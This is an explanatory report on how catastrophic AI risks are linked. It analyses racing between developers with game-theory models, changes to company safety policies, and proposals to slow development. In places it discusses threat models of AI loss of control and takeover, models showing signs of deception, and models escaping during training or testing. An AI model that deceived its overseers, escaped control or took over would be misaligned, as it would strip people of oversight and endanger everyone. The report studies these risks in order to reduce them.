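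The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how the risks are linked. In the survey, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe with no new measures. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they overlapped as much as possible, with the less likely catastrophes happening only when the most likely one did, the chance would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

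Experts expected cost-effective measures to make all 24 risks less severe. This result is equally consistent with measures that act on shared causes and with 24 separate remedies. The survey described the measures in a single sentence, so each expert could imagine a different package, and experts rated only the risks they knew about. Their written comments are more relevant because some named race pressures and first-mover advantages as conditions that contribute to the most severe risks, but the survey did not measure how much these conditions contributed to each risk.

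The AI system itself may also link the routes. Saeri and colleagues observe that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several risks at once. Protecting a model from theft, for example, keeps it away from both terrorists and hostile governments. A company can act on this shared technical cause without waiting for a treaty.

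A probability model could in principle estimate how strong the links are. The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on each other. In the map, assumptions about the technology and about safety research affect several possible failures, so its structure suits the study of shared causes. The map doesn't show how strong the dependencies are, but the team built software that can use probability estimates and planned to collect them from experts.

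More recent models give numerical estimates but are narrower in scope. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed these models in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. One group of models, published in 2025, breaks an attack into steps. The modellers ask experts how often attackers would try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow, with and without help from AI. They then simulate thousands of cases to estimate a range of yearly damage. The worked examples are all cyberattacks, which belong to the misuse route.

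Most of these models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so a whole attack is more likely to succeed than you would estimate by multiplying the chances of each step. Modellers keep the assumption because dropping it would require so many estimates. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45.

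A model of the five routes would have the same problem. The four causes have sixteen possible combined states, so giving each route a probability in each state would take eighty estimates, and more if one route can trigger another. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with a probability for each combination of causes, can hold these estimates. However, the standard kind cannot represent a loop, such as a race that weakens the institutions that would otherwise restrain it.

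In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined which government capabilities would help in several kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries were useful in the widest range of scenarios. But mobilising institutions could decide the outcome in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

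This was a pilot study in which the researchers themselves rated 13 of 65 capabilities, and they treat the rankings as tentative. It is also evidence about shared responses rather than shared causes. A fire brigade can put out both a fire started by a cigarette and one started by faulty wiring, even though the two have different causes. The study does give some support to the "weak institutions" column of the table, because a government that can respond well may stop several kinds of crisis from becoming catastrophes.

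None of these surveys or models measures how much the chance of one route changes when a shared cause or another route changes, so anyone who estimates how strong the links are has to rely mainly on judgement.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

The shared causes considered so far exist before any disaster, but routes could also be linked because the early harms of AI leave society less able to deal with later ones. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause many separate harms, and that together these could be much worse than the sum of their effects and could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

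Some of the interactions he describes involve only two harms. Cyberattacks might expose the knowledge needed to make weapons, and people alienated by inequality might be easier to deceive with disinformation. His main argument is more general. He describes four ways in which AI could weaken society's ability to respond to any problem:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. People who hoped to join the elite and failed might try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public.
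- A succession of emergencies could exhaust governments. Bales's example is COVID-19, which at its peak left Britain's health system with little spare capacity.
- Rich and powerful people could protect themselves from the damage, with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to prevent it.
- Disinformation and very rapid change could make it hard for people to agree on what is happening.

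Bales then describes three ways this could end: extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of control to AI systems, and a takeover by AI systems that seek power. These correspond to three of the five routes, and he thinks the first two make the third easier. An AI system would not need to be as capable to take over a society where a few people already hold most of the power, or where AI systems already make most of the decisions. Exhausted institutions would also be slower to notice the attempt and agree on a response.

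In Bales's account, weak institutions are a result of AI harms as well as a cause of them. The simple formula leaves this out. If he is right, preventing moderate harms such as large cyberattacks also helps keep institutions strong. Protecting society's ability to respond would then act on several routes, and he tentatively recommends this along with efforts to prevent concentration of power.

Bales gives no probabilities and claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately considers the case in which things go badly, so he leaves out most ways AI might strengthen institutions or defend against the same attacks. His argument therefore explains how the links could work, but it cannot show whether harmful interactions would outweigh helpful ones. It also assumes that change is slow enough for people to follow. If AI went from harmless to uncontrollable within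 a few weeks, earlier harms would have little time to wear institutions down.

### Reasons to expect weaker links

As the table shows, it is easy to write a causal story linking almost any route to almost any cause, which is reason enough for caution. For some routes, there is also a simple reason to think the catastrophe could happen even if the cause disappeared.

Misuse needs only one malicious group with a capable enough AI system. Such groups would exist even with no race and excellent regulators. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the AI system may work exactly as intended and have little autonomy. Racing may affect when dangerous capabilities reach attackers, but those capabilities can spread quickly without much help. AI Safety Fundamentals gives the example of GPT-3, which was the largest language model yet when OpenAI announced it. Researchers at Huawei released a model of similar size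 about a year later, and roughly six developers had done the same within another half year.

The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues also suggests that misuse differs from the other routes. Some of their loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, none of which had a substitute, whereas biological attacks needed few. Existing institutions could also handle part of the response to biological and cyber attacks, but less of the response to loss of control and concentration of power. A general increase in state capacity might therefore help against some routes much more than others.

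People could gradually lose influence to AI even without a race between AI laboratories. A bank might let AI approve its loans because other banks have lower costs, and it could use a model several years old. Bales expects groups that delegate decisions to AI to outcompete groups that refuse. He adds that AI systems may pursue easily measured goals, such as economic output, at the expense of the human wellbeing those measures are supposed to represent. An agreement among leading laboratories to slow down would give people longer to adapt but would leave these incentives in place.

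Banerjee, Blin and colleagues (2026) treat risks to democratic and social systems as distinct from the problems that most AI safety research addresses, such as unreliable or toxic models, although they call the two kinds of work complementary. Classifying the risks separately does not prove that their causes differ. Poor coordination could still connect gradual loss of influence to the other routes, since a bank that would prefer to keep people in charge faces the same coordination problem as a laboratory that would prefer to test for longer. But preventing gradual loss of influence would require agreement among a different and much larger group of people.

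Acting on the shared cause helps much less if some routes don't depend on it. Suppose that, in the strong example, misuse and gradual loss of influence each have an 11% chance regardless of the shared cause, while the other three routes keep their strong link. Every route still has an 11% chance overall. Halving the probability of the bad state then lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 8.5 percentage points instead of 14.4, and closing one of the two unlinked routes lowers it by 7.1. Working on the shared cause is still slightly better, but if it cost even modestly more, closing an unlinked route would be the better choice.

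Loss of control could also depend much more on technical difficulty than on any social condition. If alignment is easy, even hurried developers will probably succeed. If it is so hard that decades of research would not be enough, careful developers who build the system anyway will also fail. Racing and lack of time matter most between these extremes, where a few more years or a larger safety budget would decide the outcome. Five of the seven conditions that Dung and Mai examined concern how AI systems behave or how easily people can judge the systems' work, rather than the society that builds them.

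This objection is weaker than it first appears. If alignment is extremely hard, the safest choice is not to build the most capable systems at all, and that requires more coordination than a modest delay would. So a social cause could still decide the outcome, although slowing the race only a little would achieve almost nothing. AI Safety Fundamentals also points out that its argument does not depend on alignment being extraordinarily difficult. A safety problem that a careful developer could solve in a year may cause a catastrophe if a rival deploys after six months.

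These arguments make it unlikely that all five routes are linked equally strongly. There is a good case that racing is strongly linked to loss of control and war, but a poor one for misuse and gradual loss of influence. A strong cause can produce a small correlation, so measuring a small correlation would not settle how strong the links are.

### Negative links

Some changes make one route less likely and another more likely. The clearest example is limiting access to powerful AI to a few organisations, which gives careless developers and terrorists fewer opportunities to cause harm but gives those few organisations more power over everyone else. AI Safety Fundamentals recommends slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, but also reports the concern that over-centralised development could lead to authoritarian rule.

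Success against one route can also make another more likely, as when AI that reliably obeys its owner becomes more useful to a dictator. Conversely, Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. People who had lived through many such harms might also be more wary of an AI takeover, although he doubts that this would make up for the damage to their institutions. A company that hides its accidents may therefore remove a warning that would have made other routes less likely.

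State capacity is harder to classify. Bales suggests that AI in government could make a state better at responding to problems, which would offset some of the harms he describes. But in his scenario of extreme power concentration, AI also increases state capacity, and the state uses that capacity to control its citizens. Whether greater capacity makes a seizure of power more likely depends on who directs the government and who can remove them.

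A measure can still be worthwhile when the link is negative. Suppose that restricting access to AI lowers the risk of misuse from 20% to 10%, and that the risk of a seizure of power starts at 5%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, before the restriction and 0.90 × (1 − s) after it, where s is the new risk of a seizure of power. The restriction therefore lowers the total risk as long as s stays below about 15.6%.

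This calculation treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If humanity could recover from the misuse but not from the seizure of power, people might reject the measure at a much smaller value of s. A forecaster who reports only the total probability of catastrophe would hide the choice to treat the two as equally bad.

Two routes can also be negatively correlated without any such trade-off. If one government controls all advanced AI, it has no rival to fight over the technology, so a seizure of power and an AI war tend not to happen together. Two routes that each have an 11% chance and never occur together give a total risk of 22%, compared with 20.8% if they are independent. Preventing the war would not necessarily cause the seizure of power. For instance, a hotline between two governments could make war less likely without giving either of them more control over its citizens.

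The survey by Saeri and colleagues does not show that negative links are small, even though experts expected every risk to fall, including power centralisation. The experts judged each risk separately and could imagine measures designed for that risk. For example, an expert on biological weapons could picture strict limits on access to AI without having to say how those limits would affect the balance of power.

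## How competition between developers and states raises several risks

Researchers have mostly studied racing with game theory, which works out what each party would choose given what the others choose. In their models, racing generally makes disaster more likely. Results differ on whether it helps for rivals to know each other's progress, and on whether faster racing cancels out the benefits of safety research.

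### The basic racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Many later researchers have extended it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

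Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second might have a high e without hating its rivals, and so might a government that expected the winner to dominate it.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

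(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 at the original enmity would have the same effect.

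An intervention could therefore act on either the lead or the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks, though they think the technology itself mostly determines how much a team gains.

### More teams and more information

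To compare races of different kinds, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

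s = min(1, µ/(en))

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

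Going from two teams to five increases the risk in every case here except when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can make teams less careful. A team that sees a rival close behind has a clear reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether doing so would win the race. This would be a problem for anyone who wants companies or governments to be open about their progress, so it matters how well the result holds in more realistic models.

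### What later models changed

In the basic model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores kᵢ and kⱼ, the chance that state i wins is

exp(mkᵢ) ÷ [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 1, a lead of 0.3 in the score gives a 57% chance of winning, and with m = 10 it gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level returns to Δ/e. When m is low, cutting corners buys little, and states mostly don't do it. The authors point out that in the early years of nuclear research, American, German and Soviet physicists still published major results on fission, and that American secrecy grew as a bomb began to look achievable.

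Luck also changes how information affects safety. In the paper's main example, the race is safer when both states can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless m is above about 6. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this outweighs the added danger when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This condition seems likely to hold for AI, because a company in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

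The basic model also unrealistically assumes that teams choose once and cannot react. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model in which two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will then want to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

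Fast detection isn't enough if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. When this suspicion is strong, every outcome of the model is a race to disaster. When it is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Openness therefore helps most between rivals who already trust each other somewhat.

The result about the number of competitors has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed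 over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much racing changes the speed and risk of AI development. In its scenario, three laboratories go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much computing power each may use to make AI more capable lengthens the time to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

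Only the second pair of numbers is a result of the model. The first pair, 18 months and 75%, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose the assumed speed. The model also leaves out any danger after the period ends. It shows how much a common rule could achieve if the race were as intense as the scenario assumes, but not whether the real race is that intense.

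Gan also separates two reasons that laboratories race. They gain from arriving first, and they bear only part of the harm their speed might cause. The prize for arriving first accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which the two reasons are removed. The share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Making companies pay for the damage they risk would therefore leave much of the pressure to race in place if the winner still took most of the market.

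### Whether faster racing cancels out safety research

If racing makes developers careless, one response is to improve safety technology so that less care is needed. But developers may react by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may help less than expected or even increase the overall risk. For example, two states might avoid a weapon with a 20% chance of causing disaster and use one with a 5% chance. If research lowers the first weapon's risk to 12% and both states switch to it, they face more danger than before.

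The basic model produces the same effect with a small change. Let d be the chance of disaster if the winner takes no precautions, so that the overall risk is d(1 − s). The original model has d = 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's choices are:

| Chance of disaster with no precautions (d) | Safety level the leader chooses | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.35 | 52% |
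| 57% | 0.30 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.30 | 28% |

Research that lowers d to 80% raises the risk, because the rival has less to fear from cutting corners and the leader must cut more corners to stay ahead. The risk returns to its original level only when research has lowered d by more than two fifths, and further progress reduces it below that level.

Research can instead reduce how much precautions slow development. If each unit of safety takes away only half as much speed, the leader's choice becomes min(1, 2Δ/e), which in the same example allows complete safety. In a race, it is therefore better to reduce the speed lost to precautions than to make careless development less dangerous. Few projects do only one or the other, but this is a reason to favour, say, faster tests over better ways to contain the damage from an untested model.

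A second model by Fudenberg and Koh gives broadly similar results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm passes the threshold. Both firms race if the danger beyond the threshold is low, they can restrain themselves without any government if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Safety research that raises the threshold faster makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when it advances almost as fast as AI itself. Making it less dangerous to pass the threshold favours racing.

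Gan's calculation suggests that offsetting is only partial. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk under racing from 75% to about 54%. This reduction is large, but far smaller than the one from the common rule.

Governments might instead help the more safety-conscious competitor. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often reduces risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often increase it. A government would need to know how large the difference is, and every developer has a reason to exaggerate its concern for safety.

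Racing also slows safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work and into making AI more capable. Models of racing that treat safety progress as fixed, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does, therefore probably understate the harm.

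### How the pressure reaches each route

For loss of control, the safety level s mostly represents testing and the willingness to act on bad results. A company that finds signs of deception in a new model can investigate for six months or release the model and keep watching. Releasing it looks much better if a rival will release a similar model next month. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reason the same way, and officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

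Security against theft also slows development, because it restricts which researchers can use which models and takes engineers away from other work. A company in a race will probably spend less on it, which makes leaks more likely. Competition also weakens testing for misuse. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people make biological weapons, and reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

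Ending the race by having laboratories publish every finding immediately could make misuse worse, because attackers could read the findings too. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish this way slow down to the coordinated pace because none of them can get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave things out, so they would slow the race less than immediate, complete publication would.

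States can rush military technology for the same reasons. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was unlikely but, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, remained worried until after the first test. The United States went ahead partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. A race can also make war more likely by destroying opportunities to talk. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

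The model fits the gradual loss of human influence less well, because that competition has no single prize or finish. A bank that keeps people in charge of lending does not lose everything to the first bank that automates. Still, the bank faces a similar trade-off between care and cost, and so do AI companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, and warns that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. A company that insisted on human researchers at that point would probably fall behind quickly.

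### What companies have changed

Since 2025, two leading companies have added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said that its safeguards would remain "more protective".

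These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match the least careful rival, though OpenAI itself judges whether they hold. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. As of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced this commitment with a list of measures it plans to take whatever others do and a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that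 an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An appendix to the July 2026 version makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to the basic model's prediction that safety rises and falls with Δ. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

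Anthropic's case for the change goes further than the models do. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow part of the way, so the industry gets some of the benefit of a common rule, but much less than all of it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. Neither result supports the claim that a pause by one company would make the world less safe. Anthropic's argument depends on the risk that a company that falls behind will lose the ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. These results leave out that risk.

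Anthropic gives other reasons for the change besides competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. He calls the competitive pressure explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

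Evidence about testing times and security is weaker. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. In May 2025 Anthropic first activated a stricter set of safeguards. That same month, it narrowed the security standard in that set so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic describes this as a minor revision in its version log and does not mention competitors there, so the change is weak evidence of racing.

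*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with three levels of maximum risk. Participants' position in the race explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently from people playing a game. But if they behave similarly, warning them that AI is dangerous will affect their choices less than changing how far behind they feel.

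### Objections to the racing argument

Some critics think talk of a race creates much of the competitive pressure. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that AI race rhetoric could undermine cooperation on responsible development. An article in Lawfare argues that the race metaphor is also wrong, because AI competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's advances, and AI products show few of the network effects that would let the first company keep the market.

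Some historical evidence supports this view. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up its own force in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

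But a mistaken belief can still cause a real race, as the American missile buildup showed. The models also depend on what the competitors believe. Persuading two governments that a small lead in AI will decide everything raises m, and persuading them that losing would be a disaster raises e. If the critics are right about the facts, correcting these false beliefs may be an easier form of prevention than enforcing a treaty. Correcting beliefs would not be enough if automated AI research did give the first developer a lasting advantage, which is the case that most worries the modelers.

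A second objection is that competition can reward safety. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo each other's safeguards, and says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish safety frameworks.

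Anthropic also says that it could introduce these safeguards at reasonable cost, so their spread is little evidence that expensive ones would spread too. Companies can copy a cheap precaution without falling behind competitors, and customers may even prefer a product that has it. The measures Anthropic stopped promising to take alone were expensive. Relying on cheap safeguards is a more serious limitation because Dung and Mai found that the cheap alignment techniques tend to fail together.

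Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may wait to learn from a rival's experience. But they expect a race to the bottom when being first brings large advantages, and think it more likely when companies use similar technology. These conditions look much like the present AI industry, where the leading companies train similar kinds of models.

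The hardest objection is that reducing competition could make it easier for one developer to seize power. Giving one careful developer a wide lead, or merging the competitors into one project, is an obvious way to relieve the pressure in nearly all these models, but it also removes the rivals who could keep the winner in check. The basic model leaves out this risk because it gives a successful AI the same value however much power the winner gains.

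A wider lead could also increase enmity, because a rival that expects the leader to use its AI to dominate others has more reason to fear losing. In the formula, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.6. If the lead doubles to 0.6 and enmity rises to 1 as a result, safety is still 0.6, and the chance of disaster remains 40%. The wider lead would then increase the danger of a seizure of power without making anyone safer. Lowering enmity avoids this problem. Slowing all the competitors together, as the leaders of several AI companies proposed in September 2026, also avoids it, provided that whoever enforces the limit does not gain the same kind of power.

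## Too little time, and what a slowdown would change

Racing leaves developers less time for safety work, but even a company with no rivals could build dangerous AI before anyone knew how to control it, or years before governments passed laws about it. Supporters of a slowdown argue that extra time would help against all five routes to catastrophe, because each has defences that take months or years to prepare.

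### The gap between capability and defence

These defences include alignment research, software patches, vaccines, laws on what a government may do with AI, and treaties on military uses of AI. Preparing for a gradual loss of human influence may take the longest, because workers, schools and voters would have to adjust to AI doing much of their work and choose which decisions to keep.

Some of this work gets faster as AI improves, and some doesn't. Suppose that AI capability doubles every T months. Preparing a defence takes c months that nothing can shorten, such as a clinical trial or a session of parliament, and then a further period in which AI does the work and capability doubles k times. When the defence is ready, the number of doublings since the danger appeared is

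gap = c/T + k

If c is 12 months, k is 1 and capability doubles every four months, the gap is four doublings, so the defence has to cope with AI 16 times as capable as the AI that prompted it. If capability doubled every eight months instead, the gap would be 2.5 doublings, and the AI would be a little under six times as capable. Cutting c to six months at the original speed would have the same effect.

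Much of the disagreement about slowdowns is about the size of c. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all safety work will think c is close to zero, in which case slowing down changes almost nothing. The size of c also differs between defences. Lengthening T from four months to eight narrows the gap by an eighth of a doubling for a patch that takes a month, and by 4.5 doublings for a law that takes three years.

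Even for software, c can be much longer than a month. The fix for a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, took more than half a year to reach users. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how Brotli's maintainers corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but released a new version only after OpenAI found that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. More time would have helped here only if somebody had used it to publish the fix.

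### How fast AI is advancing

One common measure of AI progress, from the nonprofit METR, is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human professional would need. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, about the longest METR could measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before.

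Wiblin cautions that the tasks are clearly specified, which suits AI, and that AI never succeeds at about a third of the tasks at the limit of its ability. The people in the comparison had also never seen the code before, and someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. But even if the results exaggerate AI's ability tenfold, at the present rate of progress AI would make up the difference in about 13 months.

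It is less clear whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its internal repositories in May 2026, up from under 10% before early 2025, and that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that this mostly showed faster programming under human oversight, which is very different from AI improving itself.

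Wiblin similarly distinguishes writing software from the rest of AI research. As AI takes over the software, researchers spend less of their time on it, and the remaining work may include long, messy tasks at which AI could lag for many years. But in November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The interview also appeared in Arabic as Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models improve themselves"). Amodei (2026) likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation.

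AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If programming took 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Kavukcuoglu and Amodei seem to have a larger effect in mind, though they may be counting any help from AI as self-improvement. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to talk about acceleration, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing three days before it published its report.

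If research does speed itself up, T will keep falling. If capability doubled every two months, the defence in the earlier example would arrive after seven doublings, when AI was 128 times as capable.

### What a slowdown can limit

A slowdown can limit the computing power that developers use to train models, limit how much AI research they hand over to AI systems, or delay the release of finished models. These measures would affect the five routes differently. The entries in this table are judgements, and all assume the limit holds.

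| | Limit on training compute | Limit on automated AI research | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Helps: researchers have longer with each generation | Helps most: people stay involved, and sudden jumps become less likely | Helps little: models can escape during training or testing |
| Misuse for mass harm | Helps against future models only | Helps against future models only | Helps: defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model |
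| Seizure of power | Helps if the limit also binds governments | Helps: one group is less likely to leap far ahead | May do harm: insiders have better AI than everyone else |
| War | Helps if rival states slow down too | Helps if rival states slow down too | Little effect |
| Gradual loss of influence | Little effect: existing models can already take over many decisions | Little effect outside AI companies | Helps: workplaces and laws have longer to adjust |

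Anthropic delayed a release in this way in April 2026. Its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave access only to about 40 organisations that could help fix them, and in June to about 150. Analysts at Fudan University treat this as part of Anthropic's effort to build a reputation for safety. It may have been, but the delay also gave defenders a head start of several months. It did not slow Anthropic's own research, and the company's employees could use a model that was not for sale.

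Who slows down matters as much as what they limit. A company that slows down alone gains time to make its own models safer but does not reduce the danger from anyone else's. If all the leading companies in one country slowed down together, they would face less pressure from each other, but a rival country might catch up. A worldwide slowdown could make war less likely by reducing countries' fear of falling behind. Amodei proposes starting with companies in democratic countries and then including the rest of the world. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, asks the American government to help develop the tools for this.

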